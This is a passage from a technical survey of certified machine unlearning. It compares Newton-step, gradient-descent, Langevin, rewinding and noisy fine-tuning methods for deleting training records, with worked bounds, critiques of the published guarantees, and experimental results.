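On LSUN at ε = 1, supporting more than 10,000 expected removals before retraining, about 1% of the data, lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. On SST, a model with no support for removal scored 89.0%, and supporting many removals again lowered accuracy only slightly. In the MNIST experiments, raising λ or σ allowed more removals but lowered accuracy. Removing oddly shaped 3s and 8s required the largest updates, and removing typical digits required the smallest.

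On LSUN, 10,000 separate removals take about 80 minutes, while retraining after each one would take two weeks. But few organisations need to retrain after each request, since current law gives them 30 days, as Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) note in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*. A company that collected requests and retrained once a month would need two minutes a month and lose no accuracy, whereas the certified model is five points less accurate from the first day, even if nobody asks for deletion. At this scale the mechanism makes sense mainly where a deletion has to take effect immediately.

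### The running total as a record of deletion

The certificate covers only the published model. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues test the mechanism against deletion-compliance, so this argument is an inference from the two definitions. Suppose a company X runs the mechanism and shows the model to nobody. In the real run, Y sends a record and later deletes it, so β ends above zero. In the ideal run, Y sends nothing, nobody deletes anything, and β is zero. Anyone who inspects X's memory can tell the runs apart with certainty, so the statistical distance between them is 1, the largest possible. X can't discard β, because it needs β to know when to retrain.

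X also retrains sooner in the real run, because Y's deletion has already used part of the budget. Suppose Z, who represents everyone else, has records in the training set and deletes them one by one. If X confirms most deletions in half a second but needs two minutes when it retrains, Z can tell the two runs apart without seeing any of X's memory.

In the weaker variant that Garg and colleagues suggest, both runs include a deletion. The worst-case bound gives the same β in both runs, because β then depends only on the number of records and deletions. With the measured bound, β grows more when the deleted record is unusual, so X's memory still shows whether the person was an outlier. Yet the mechanism is practical only with the measured bound. Even without β, the weights would fail the original definition, because Gaussian noise at ε = 1 leaves a statistical distance that is not negligible.

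The definition of Ginart and colleagues also rules out saving β, because it treats saved metadata as part of the model. Retraining on R gives β = 0, but a Newton removal does not.

### Deletions that exhaust the budget

Unusual records use up more of the budget, so someone can exhaust it on purpose. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) consider an attacker who controls some of the users, submits slightly altered training records chosen to make β grow as fast as possible, and later asks for their deletion. The company then has to retrain more often, and removal can end up saving no computation. The privacy guarantee still holds because retraining always satisfies it. Marchant and colleagues point out that the formal definitions put no practical limit on computation.

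Ordinary requests can have a similar effect when they come from one group of people or concern one topic. The LSUN figure of 10,000 is an expected number of removals, and removing many unusual records would use up the budget sooner. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026; Jinduo Guo, not Chuan Guo of the original mechanism) argue that Newton-based methods assume the deleted records are a random sample of the data. That overstates the problem for linear models, because Theorem 1 holds for every dataset and every record, so a biased set of deletions uses up the budget sooner but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

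### As many parameters as records

In the worked example, λ stays fixed as the data grow, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Removal is harder when a model has about as many parameters as records. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) and *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) let n and d grow together and keep the total penalty fixed. In the notation used here, λ then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the bound of Theorem 1 grows in proportion to n.

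Both groups therefore drop the worst-case guarantee. They assume that the records are random draws from a well-behaved distribution and prove bounds that hold with high probability over those draws. The certificate covers every record in a typical dataset but gives no guarantee for an atypical one. For one deletion, a single Newton step brings the weights within about 1/√n of the retrained weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a second step reduces the distance to about 1/n. Both groups add noise to the weights after the last step and, like Sekhari and colleagues, compare the result with the mechanism's output on an empty request.

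They nevertheless disagree about whether one step is enough.

| | Zou and colleagues | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | ε-indistinguishability with δ = 0 | no test beats telling N(0, 1) from N(ε, 1) |
| Noise | density falls off as e^(−ε‖b‖/r) | normal, with σ = r/ε |
| Typical length of the noise | d·r/ε | √d·r/ε |
| Effect on predictions after one step | does not shrink as n grows | shrinks roughly as 1/√n |
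| Steps needed for one deletion | two | one |

The noise has to hide a distance r. The features of a new record have a length of about 1 and spread over d directions, so noise of length ‖b‖ changes its prediction by about ‖b‖/√d. With the noise that Zou and colleagues use, this change is √d·r/ε. After one step r is about 1/√n, and since d grows with n, the change in the prediction does not shrink to zero as n grows. After two steps, it does. Gaussian noise changes the prediction by only r/ε, so one step is enough. The Newton step is equally accurate in both analyses, but they reach different conclusions because they use different guarantees, and the guarantee determines which noise the method can use.

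Zou and colleagues also give a formula for the number of steps that larger deletions need. For ten records out of 10,000 it gives four steps, though the formula is a limit for large n and only a rough guide at that size. Their theory covers cases where the number of deletions grows more slowly than the cube root of n. The theory of Pandey and colleagues covers only slightly less than the fourth root, which is 10 when n = 10,000.

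The same value of ε does not mean the same protection in the two papers. At ε = 1, an observer who tolerates 5% false alarms can detect at most 13.6% of deletions under the pure ε promise of Zou and colleagues, but 26% under that of Pandey and colleagues. Nearly doubling the normal noise would close that gap, and because this is a constant factor, the advantage in high dimensions would remain. But the pure ε promise would still be stronger against an observer who tolerates very few false alarms. At one false alarm in 10,000, the observer would detect about 2.7 deletions in 10,000 under the pure ε promise and 7.6 under the other.

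Pandey and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. In logistic regression with n = d between 500 and 5,000, the error after one Newton step fell roughly as 1/√d with their Gaussian noise but did not fall with the other noise. Gaussian noise was clearly better on film reviews with 3,161 features and 1,579 records, and the two methods performed about equally well on MNIST digits with 784 features and 1,200 records.

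The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies the step in Zou and colleagues' Newton method as computed at 32-bit and 64-bit precision, by comparing it with a verified solution on the retain set.

### Cheaper updates

Inverting the Hessian of a model with d weights takes about d³ operations. This is manageable for 784 weights, but 100,000 weights would require 10¹⁵ operations per deletion. Suriyakumar and Wilson invert the Hessian of the full dataset once and reuse the stored inverse, so each deletion takes only about d² operations. Their update is the influence update from the previous section with noise added. For strongly convex losses with bounded gradients and smoothly varying Hessians, they prove that the error before noise is at most of order m²/n². Unlike the original theorem,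 their method also covers penalties with sharp corners, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

They also found a flaw that affects every approximate method published before theirs. Developers often choose λ by cross-validation, which means training with several values on part of the data and keeping the one that predicts the rest best. The deleted person's record influenced that choice. Retraining the whole pipeline without the record might select a different λ and produce quite different weights, but a Newton step keeps the old λ. The certificate is based on a comparison between the updated model and one retrained at the same λ, so it doesn't account for this influence.

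*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids computing the full Hessian matrix. It compares two hypothetical runs of stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model in many small steps on small batches of data. The runs start from the same point and use the data in the same order, but only one includes record u. Each time u appears in a batch, it pushes the runs apart by its gradient times the step size, divided by the batch size. Each step without u multiplies the gap by approximately I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η the step size and H the Hessian on that batch. Tracking these changes through training gives a single vector that estimates the final gap caused by u. This requires only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

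The developer calculates one such vector for every training record before any requests arrive. To delete a record, the developer adds its vector to the weights, adds noise and discards the vector. The vectors of several records add up, so it makes no difference whether requests arrive together or separately.

Qiao and colleagues deleted 20% of the data from a logistic regression on MNIST, one record at a time, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. Their method took 0.0073 seconds for all the deletions, compared with 509 seconds for Newton steps and 23 seconds with a stored inverse. Its accuracy was 0.25 points below retraining, while both other methods were 1.5 points below. The method was similarly fast on a small neural network, but with ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, which provide essentially no guarantee.

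This method shifts computation from deletion to training and requires storing a vector for each record. Computing all the vectors takes about n²d operations, and storing them takes n·d numbers. For a million records and ten million parameters, that is about 40 terabytes at four bytes per number. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are a privacy risk and suggest that each user keep their own and submit it with the deletion request. Even then, the remaining vectors still carry traces of the deleted record, because each was calculated along a training run that included it.

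### Taking more than one step

When β nears the budget, another Newton step is an alternative to retraining. The second step starts from a model whose residual is already small, so its error is much smaller. In the worked example with λ = 0.01, each further step turns a residual bound r into 0.25r², so the bounds after one, two, three and four steps are 1, 0.25, 0.016 and 0.00006. With λ = 0.001, the rule is 25r² and the bound starts at 100, so it grows with each step and gives no useful guarantee for further steps.

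A plain Newton step relies on its quadratic approximation however far it moves the parameters. Guo and Cao limit each step to a trust region, a ball within which the approximation is reliable, and repeat until the gradient is small. In tests with biased deletions, their method's F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, was 1.37 points below the retrained model's on MNIST, compared with 3.94 for the one-step method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 3.15 points below, compared with 9.28 for an existing method for neural networks. These scores measure usefulness, not privacy. The certificate requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change near each step, which Guo and Cao estimate numerically in practice. If the estimate is too low, the method adds too little noise.

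*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* gives a cleaner theory for linear models, including logistic regression. The method adds a term to each Hessian proportional to the current size of the gradient. This term keeps the steps short far from the solution and almost disappears close to it, where the method becomes an ordinary Newton method. The method converges from any starting point, so it covers large deletions that move the minimiser a long way.

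With the usual squared penalty, the number of steps depends mainly on the square root of f·π/μ, where f is the fraction of the data deleted, μ is the strength of the penalty, and π measures how poorly the trained model fits the deleted records. The number depends only logarithmically on ε, δ and the required accuracy, so a much stricter certificate needs only a few more steps. Each step requires a pass over the retained data.

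The method also adds less noise in directions where the retained records vary a lot, because changing the weights there would alter many predictions, and more where they vary little. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) likewise scales the noise for a Newton step to the retained data instead of to the worst possible dataset. Both are safe because the two runs that the certificate compares end with the same retain set R, so noise whose size and shape depend only on R carries no information about U.

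## Removal by gradient descent on the remaining data

A Newton step needs the Hessian, which has 10¹⁴ entries for a model with ten million weights. A gradient has only one entry per weight, and developers already train large models by gradient descent, which moves the weights a short way against the gradient at each step. The simplest way to use gradient descent for deletion is to train the current model for a few more steps on the retain set R. Papers on neural networks call this fine-tuning and often use it as a baseline, without proving that it deletes anything. *Descent-to-Delete*, by Neel and colleagues, gives a proof for well-behaved losses.

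### Descent-to-Delete

1. In training, run gradient descent on D until the model is close to the minimiser, and save the result.
2. Publish the saved model with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight.
3. When someone asks for deletion, take K gradient steps on the remaining data, starting from the saved model. Save the new model and publish it with fresh noise.

Neel and colleagues assume that every record's loss curves upwards by at least λ and at most Λ in every direction, and that no record's gradient is longer than C. One deletion then moves the minimiser by at most 2C/(λn). They double this to s = 4C/(λn), because later requests may shrink the data to half its original size. Each gradient step with step size 2/(λ + Λ) multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most

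γ = (Λ − λ)/(Λ + λ).

Suppose the saved model lies within e of the old minimiser. It then lies within e + s of the new one, and K steps reduce this to γᴷ(e + s). The error therefore stays the same from one request to the next when

e = s · γᴷ/(1 − γᴷ).

If training ends within this distance, the saved model stays within it after any number of deletion requests, because each deletion also shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. A retrained model lies within the same distance of the same minimiser, so the two models are at most 2e apart, and the noise only has to mask a difference of that size.

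The table is for the earlier logistic regression with a thousand records, λ = 0.1 and C = 1. Its curvature is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so γ is 0.56 and s is 0.04. The other settings are ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and a starting point for retraining that is at most 20 away from the minimiser.

| Steps per deletion | Lasting error e | Noise σ per weight | Steps to retrain equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 13 |
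| 2 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.020 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.0010 | 22 |

Each step needs a gradient for every remaining record, so a five-step deletion takes about 5,000 gradient computations, while retraining takes about 17,000. Deletion takes 12 fewer steps than retraining in every row. Retraining needs those extra steps to get from an arbitrary starting point to within one record's influence of the minimiser, where deletion starts. The difference grows only with the logarithm of n, to 24 steps for a million records. With 100 weights, the noise raises the average loss by at most about 0.007 at five steps and 0.00002 at ten. Neel and colleagues ran no experiments.

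They also state that the published models are themselves differentially private, so that an observer who sees the model before and after a deletion learns little. In this example, that is true only when a deletion uses one or two steps. At ten steps, the noise is 0.001 per weight, but one record can move the weights by 0.02.

### Long sequences and flatter losses

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm strong if, at a fixed accuracy, the work per request grows at most logarithmically with the number of requests so far, and weak if the work or the error grows polynomially. Descent-to-Delete is strong, while the Newton mechanism of Guo and colleagues is weak because its residuals add up until the developer retrains.

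The version described so far stores the model without noise and keeps it secret. In the example above, starting each deletion from the published model instead takes 15 steps for the first request and 16 for the millionth, compared with 22 for retraining.

The accuracy guarantee is much weaker if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Such a loss may have many minimisers, and one deletion can move them a long way. Neel and colleagues add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to make the loss strongly convex. A larger λ reduces the noise but moves the solution further from a minimiser of the original loss. With the best choice of λ and ignoring constants, the excess loss after K steps falls as (√d/(εnK))^(2/5), compared with d·e^(−K)/(ε²n²) for a strongly convex loss. Halving the excess loss therefore takes 5.7 times as many steps, whereas with a strongly convex loss it takes a fixed number of extra steps.

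For 100 weights, a million records, ε = 1 and K = 10, the convex formula gives an excess loss of about 0.004, which retraining would need about 250 steps to reach. A weak variant reaches 0.002 but needs i²K steps for the i-th request. The eighth deletion therefore takes 640 steps, while retraining to the same loss would take about 560.

### Noise at every step

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add noise throughout training and deletion instead of once at the end. Each step is

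w ← Π( w − η∇L(w) + √(2η)·σ·Z )

where η is the step size, Z is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers, and Π pulls the result back into a ball of fixed radius if it has left it. If the developer runs this for long enough, the model settles into one distribution that depends on the data and not on the starting point. To delete a record, the developer continues the same procedure on the changed data, and the distribution drifts towards the one that retraining would give. Every saved model already contains noise, so there is no secret state.

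The guarantee uses the Rényi divergence of order α. For a strongly convex loss and one deleted record, the divergence before any deletion step is at most 4αC²/(λσ²n²), so doubling the data divides this bound by four. The divergence then shrinks by a constant factor at each deletion step.

The experiments used logistic regression on MNIST digits and on features that a public network extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs. For ε between 0.1 and 5, deleting one record with a single step gave accuracy close to that of retraining, which took 10,000 steps. This comparison makes deletion look better than it should. At ε = 1 the suitable order is about α = 20, and there one step can lower the bound by at most 10%, so nearly all the protection came from the noise in training. Retraining also started from weights around 1,000, far from the solution, and ran long enough to ensure convergence.

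Deleting 100 records at ε = 1 is a better test. It took up to about 2,500 steps, a quarter as many as retraining, with similar accuracy. In a related comparison, every method reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Chien and colleagues' method needed 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete when deleting 20 records at a time, but could need more when deleting five at a time.

The theorem also covers nonconvex losses, where the rate of decay depends exponentially on the noise and the radius of the ball. With a radius of 1, η = 0.1, σ = 0.03 and gradient norms of at most 1, the guaranteed progress per step is below 10^−11,000. Chien and colleagues say the bound is too loose to use.

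The same group replaced full passes with small batches of records in a fixed order. In Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the divergence after K passes over the data is roughly

αZ²c^(2Kn/b) / (2ησ²), with c = 1 − ηλ,

where b is the batch size and Z bounds the distance between the training runs with and without the record. In the thousand-record example with η = 1/Λ, a full-batch pass shrinks the divergence by half. A pass in batches of 100 makes ten updates and shrinks it by a factor of about 840. Small batches also let the two runs drift further apart in training, which raises Z from 0.02 to 0.059. The net result after one pass is still a divergence about 50 times smaller.

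This method used 2% of the gradient computations of earlier certified gradient methods in the small-batch setting and 10% in the full-batch setting, at equal privacy and similar accuracy. These percentages are relative to other deletion methods, not to retraining. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, c is 1 and the bound falls only in proportion to one over the number of steps.

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* points out that noisy updates of this kind save computation only if the deletion takes far fewer steps than training did.

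### Using the deleted records' own gradients

The certified gradient methods so far run gradient descent on the remaining data R and use the forget set U only to decide how much noise to add. *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the gradients of U to choose the steps.

The problem they address is the randomness of small batches. Near the minimiser w* of the full data, the average gradient over R is tiny, but the gradient of any single record may still be as long as C. Descent on single records therefore jumps around and converges slowly. Their method, VRU, picks a random retained record r and a random deleted record u, and steps along

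∇ℓ(w, r) − ∇ℓ(w*, r) − (f/(1 − f))·∇ℓ(w*, u)

where f is the fraction of the data to delete. At w* the gradients of all the records cancel, so the last two terms average to zero and the step points in the right direction on average. While w stays near w*, the terms for r nearly cancel, and the term for u is small because f is small.

With f = 0.001, λ = 0.1, Λ = 0.35 and C = 1, the solution for R lies within 0.01 of w*, and VRU keeps w within the same distance of w*. The terms for r then differ by at most 0.0035 and the term for u is at most 0.001, so each step direction has length at most about 0.0045, while an ordinary single-record gradient can have length up to 1. After the last step, VRU adds Gaussian noise scaled to a bound on the remaining error.

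Ignoring other factors, retraining to an average loss within e of the minimum takes a number of steps proportional to 1/e. The best earlier certified gradient method, which adds noise and then descends on R, takes f²/e² steps, so it is slower than retraining once e falls below f². VRU takes f²/e steps, so its advantage over retraining does not depend on e. Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that, on the hardest losses, VRU beats every certified gradient method that ignores U, provided that e is small enough and the deleted and retained records come from separate regions of the data space.

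The omitted factors are large, however. For 100 weights at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the theorem's bound has VRU taking about 800,000·f² times as many steps as retraining, before further constants. This ratio is 0.8 at f = 0.001 and 0.008 at f = 0.0001, so the theory supports a saving only for very small deletions. The proof also requires strong convexity and a start at the exact minimiser.

The measured results are better than this bound suggests. On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, with a budget of ten passes over the data, VRU had the lowest excess loss at every f from 0.001 to 0.1. At f = 0.001 the gap was nearly a factor of 100. In a separate test at f = 0.1, uncertified methods had a lower loss than VRU, because VRU's noise grows with f. The certificate behind the ten-pass results is weak, since the noise's standard deviation only equalled the distance it had to hide, which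 corresponds to ε of about 3.8 at δ = 0.0001. Van Waerebeke and colleagues also measured that distance directly, because a worst-case value was intractable to compute, and gave it to each method that needed it. A developer would normally have to retrain the model to measure it.

### Going back to a checkpoint

When the loss is nonconvex, fine-tuning from the final model has no single minimiser to approach. It may settle near a different local minimum from the retrained model, or barely move because the gradient at the final model is already close to zero. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) avoids the need for a minimiser by comparing whole training runs that start from the same point. The developer takes T gradient steps on D, saves the weights from K steps before the end, and publishes the final weights with added noise. To delete U, the developer returns to the saved weights, takes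 K gradient steps on R and adds fresh noise.

The proof follows the original run and an imagined retraining run from their common start. Each step on different data pushes them apart a little, and each step also stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηΛn/(n − m). After T − K steps the developer rewinds. From then on both runs use R, so nothing new pushes them apart, and each step stretches the gap by at most 1 + ηΛ. The final gap is therefore at most (2mC/(Λn))·h(K), where

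h(K) = [ (1 + ηΛn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1 ] · (1 + ηΛ)^K.

Gaussian noise scaled to this gap gives the certificate. At K = T the procedure is ordinary retraining and h is zero. The loss may have any shape as long as its gradient changes at a limited rate and no record's gradient is longer than C. Every step must use the full gradient and the same small step size. The developer does not need to have planned for deletion. If no checkpoint was saved, the developer can recover one by solving for each earlier step in turn, which works when η is below 1/Λ.

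The weakness is that h falls very slowly. One of Mu and Klabjan's models predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay in hospital for more than a week. They trained it for about 3,600 steps with η = 0.01, estimated C ≈ 0.59 and Λ ≈ 0.21, and deleted about 1% of the data. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following.

| Share of training repeated | Bound on the gap | Noise σ at ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 |
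|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104 | 453 |
| 50% | 98 | 426 |
| 90% | 51 | 223 |
| 99% | 7 | 30 |

(As printed, their formula for estimating Λ divides the change in the weights by the change in the gradient, the reverse of the definition. If the code did the same, the real bounds are far larger.)

The main comparisons used σ = 0.01, which is tens of thousands of times smaller than ε = 1 requires at 50%. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that they got reasonable accuracy only at very high ε, where ε is useful as a relative scale but is not a meaningful guarantee. They report the same for the other certified methods they tested.

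The measurements therefore show how rewinding performs in practice, not what the certificate guarantees. For the hospital model, repeating 23% of training took 58 seconds, against 231 seconds for full training. The test AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed at 0.73. A larger network with 11 million weights classified celebrity photographs as male or female, and about 2% of the data was deleted. Repeating 19% of training took 0.9 hours instead of 4.6. Repeating 37% gave an AUC of 0.953, against 0.984 for retraining without noise.

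Mu and Klabjan also tried to detect the deleted celebrities with an attack that compares the models before and after deletion. Its AUC was 0.68 after 37% rewinding and 0.81 after full retraining, where 0.5 is guessing. A retrained model is not trained on the deleted photographs, so the attack must have partly detected something else, such as differences between the groups of people, and a score below that of retraining is not evidence of more thorough deletion.

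### Descending or rewinding with random batches

Developers rarely compute full gradients, so *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) analyses both methods with random batches. The proof pairs the random choices of the two runs so that both runs draw the same records as often as possible. The table gives the resulting bound on the expected distance between the rewound and retrained models when the weights stay inside a fixed region. In the bound, q = √(1 − λη).

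| Loss | Expected distance after repeating K of T steps |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 2ηCm(qᴷ − qᵀ) / (n(1 − q)) |
| Convex | 2ηCm(T − K) / n |
| Nonconvex | 2Cm((1 + ηΛ)ᵀ − (1 + ηΛ)ᴷ) / (nΛ) |

(The printed theorem has λ in place of 1 − q in the first row. Summing the series gives 1 − q, which is smaller than λ at ordinary step sizes, so the printed bound is too low.) Without a fixed region, each bound grows by a further factor of √(T − K).

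The noise has to cover runs in which the distance exceeds its expected value. Mu and Klabjan use Markov's inequality, by which the distance exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.0001, the noise must therefore be 10,000 times larger than the expected distance alone would require. With a strongly convex loss, extra steps can offset this factor. In the thousand-record example, bringing σ down to 0.02 at ε = 1 takes about 270 small-batch steps however long training was, and about 220 of them are needed because of the factor of 10,000. With a loss that is only convex, reducing the distance by that factor would mean repeating 99.99% of training.

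For strongly convex losses, descending from the final model needs a factor of only 100, because the proof bounds the average squared distance. However, more steps cannot reduce the error below a floor proportional to the step size, and the deleted fraction must be small. If training started near the solution, descending may not take less computation than retraining, whereas rewinding always repeats fewer steps than training took. *Descend or Rewind?* gives no guarantee for descending on other losses.

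The experiments used the same hospital and celebrity data, and the comparison of distances left out the noise. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the model towards the retrained one. Descending moved it away from both the original and the retrained models and improved its predictions on all the data, including the deleted patients. On the celebrity data, rewinding lowered performance on the deleted photographs but did not bring the weights noticeably closer to the retrained ones, and descending hardly changed the model.

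## Certified deletion for neural networks

Nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the weights of a neural network. Strongly convex losses have such a bound, and certificates that need little noise rely on it. A network's loss has many minima, and a single record can determine which is lowest. Suppose a model has one weight w, and the retained records give the loss (w² − 1)² − 0.0005w, which is lowest near w = 1. Adding a record with the loss 0.001w moves the lowest point to near −1. Deleting that record should therefore move the weight by about 2, although the record's gradient is only 0.001.

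Newton steps also go wrong on this loss. The loss curves downwards at w = 0.3, so a Newton step moves w to about −0.07, next to the peak at 0, although the nearest minimum is at 1. Where a loss is nearly flat, the inverse Hessian is very large, and so is the step. The Hessian of a large network is also hard to store. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes an approximate inverse Hessian that updates a recurrent network with 3.3 million weights in under 30 seconds, but the approximation weakens the guarantee. When Qiao and colleagues tested larger networks, the methods that compute the Hessian exactly ran out of memory.

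Guo and colleagues listed non-convex losses as an open problem in 2020 and thought a solution might need a local analysis of the loss, to show that deleting a record does not push the model out of its minimum. The theory in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (July 2026) still needs a penalty of positive strength μ, and the number of steps required grows without limit as μ approaches zero. Work on neural networks has instead limited deletion to the last layers, altered the Hessian to behave like that of a convex loss, or added so much noise during further training that the starting point hardly matters.

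### Deleting only from the last layer

The simplest solution is to keep private data out of most of the network. Guo and colleagues did this in the scene and film-review experiments described earlier, where a deletion changes only a linear classifier. The features came from two large networks trained on public data, ResNeXt-101 for images and RoBERTa for text. "Public" here means only that nobody expects deletion requests for the data. ResNeXt-101 was trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate does not cover deletion requests from the people who posted them.

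Theorem 5 of their paper covers feature extractors trained on private records. If the extractor's training is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and the linear model on top has (ε₂, δ₂)-certified removal, the whole model has (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal. When the extractor trained on D is kept fixed, the Newton step gives a linear model that is hard to distinguish from one retrained on R with the same extractor. Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether the extractor itself was trained on D or R, and training a linear model on its features cannot make this easier to tell, because that is only further computation.

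They tested this on SVHN, which has 73,257 training photographs of house-number digits, using a small network with two convolutional layers. To allow ten deletions, they trained the extractor with a tenth of the intended ε per record and relied on the group privacy rule for differential privacy. At a total ε of about 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, this model classified 71.2% of digits correctly, compared with 22.7% for a network trained privately from end to end. The linear layer needs much less noise than the full network would, and it can partly correct for noisy features.

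A deletion took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than an hour and a half. But the extractor accounts for about ten elevenths of the total ε, so most of the protection comes from private training before any deletion request. The guarantee covers only ten deletions, about one photograph in 7,000, after which the developer must retrain the whole network.

### Newton steps on an altered Hessian

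Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the Newton step to all the weights. They confine the weights to a ball of radius C during training, and they add a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, large enough to make it curve upwards in every direction. They never invert the matrix. They estimate the step from 1,000 random samples of the Hessian, which on their smallest network was 470 times faster than the exact calculation. Leaving out the sampling error, the updated weights lie within

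2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

of the retrained ones, where M limits how fast the Hessian changes and λ_min is its smallest curvature in any direction.

When λ_min is zero or negative, which is the case the method exists to handle, this bound is never less than 2C. The developer could have claimed a bound of 2C by keeping the old model, because any two models in the ball are at most 2C apart. Raising λ brings the bound down towards 2C and shrinks the Newton step towards zero.

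Zhang and colleagues deleted 1,000 images from All-CNN, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with C = 20. As λ rose from 10 to 10,000, the calculated bound on the distance to the retrained network fell from 390 to 44, just above 2C = 40, while the true distance stayed at 26.2. The network's F1 score on the deleted images was 88.0 before deletion and 87.8 after, compared with 82.7 for a retrained network. A later correction to the theorem enlarges the sampling error. With the values Zhang and colleagues chose for All-CNN, the corrected bound is above 1,000 for every λ.

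They report ε between 100 and 5,000 with δ between 0.1 and 1, and every mechanism satisfies the definition at δ = 1. Their algorithm sets the noise by the classical Gaussian formula, which fails for large ε. On MNIST they used C = 10 and noise of 0.01 per weight, and for a distance of 20 the exact Gaussian condition gives an ε of about two million at δ = 0.1. They also chose the limits on the gradient and the Hessian by hand, because nobody can calculate them for a real network, and they acknowledge that this makes the stated level imprecise. The certificate gives no meaningful guarantee for any network size they tried, up to a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights trained on SVHN. The update was more than ten times faster than retraining.

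### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues do not try to land near the retrained model. They add noise until the model's starting point no longer shows. *SoK* describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical way to certify deletion for non-convex losses. The procedure starts from the trained weights and uses only the retain set:

1. If the weight vector is longer than C₀, shrink it to length C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch from R, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
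3. Multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, take a step of size η against the shrunken gradient, and add normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T steps are complete, then train on R in the ordinary way, with no noise or clipping.

The ordinary training at the end costs no privacy, because it is further computation that never touches U.

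The proof compares this run with a hypothetical one that starts from the retrained model A(R) and draws the same batches. After clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs also clip their gradients, so the gradients differ by at most 2C₁. One step therefore turns a gap of g into at most (1 − ηλ)g + 2ηC₁. Earlier proofs for non-convex losses needed a known limit on how fast the gradient changes, which nobody can compute for a large network. Clipping replaces this with limits the developer chooses, so the proof needs no assumption about the loss or how the developer trained the model.

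The noise at each step can then hide part of the gap. Hiding a piece of length a adds αa²/(2σ²) to the Rényi divergence of order α, and whatever stays unhidden carries over to the next step. By the last step the noise must have hidden everything. The square makes it worth spreading the work out, since a gap of 10 costs 100 units if one step hides it all and 10 units if ten steps hide 1 each. With no penalty, the whole gap is 2C₀ + 2ηC₁T and the divergence is at most

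2α(C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (Tσ²),

which is smallest at T = C₀/(ηC₁).

For C₀ = C₁ = 1 and η = 0.01, the method takes 100 steps, each adding a fifth of the noise that a single addition would need. The total noise is still twice that of the single addition, because the clipped gradients keep widening the gap. The method gains only because the network can repair some of the damage between steps. With a penalty, the original gap shrinks exponentially, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of C₀, but the trained weights shrink just as fast.

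In a second version, Koloskova and colleagues clip the weights, instead of the gradients, to length C₂ after every step. Any two clipped models are then at most 2C₂ apart, so the noise added next makes the distributions of the two runs overlap, however far apart the weights were before clipping. At ε = 1 and σ = C₂, each step multiplies the remaining δ by at most 0.51, and eighteen steps bring it from 1 to below 0.00001. But in a network with 20,000 weights, the noise added in the last step is about 141 times as long as the longest weight vector that the clipping allows.

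### What noisy fine-tuning achieved

Koloskova and colleagues trained a network of about 4,000 weights on MNIST and one of about 20,000 on CIFAR-10, then deleted a random 10% of the data at a stated ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps and cut accuracy severely, but ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. The table gives the number of passes over the data that each method needed on CIFAR-10. Output perturbation, the baseline described earlier, adds all the noise at once.

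| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving over retraining shrinks as the target accuracy rises, and 50% is a low score for CIFAR-10. In another test, they froze a ResNet-18 trained on public images and deleted data only from a three-layer head with roughly 18,000 weights. The head reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, about 10% fewer than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. A head trained with differential privacy never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50 and with only 0.5% of the data to delete.

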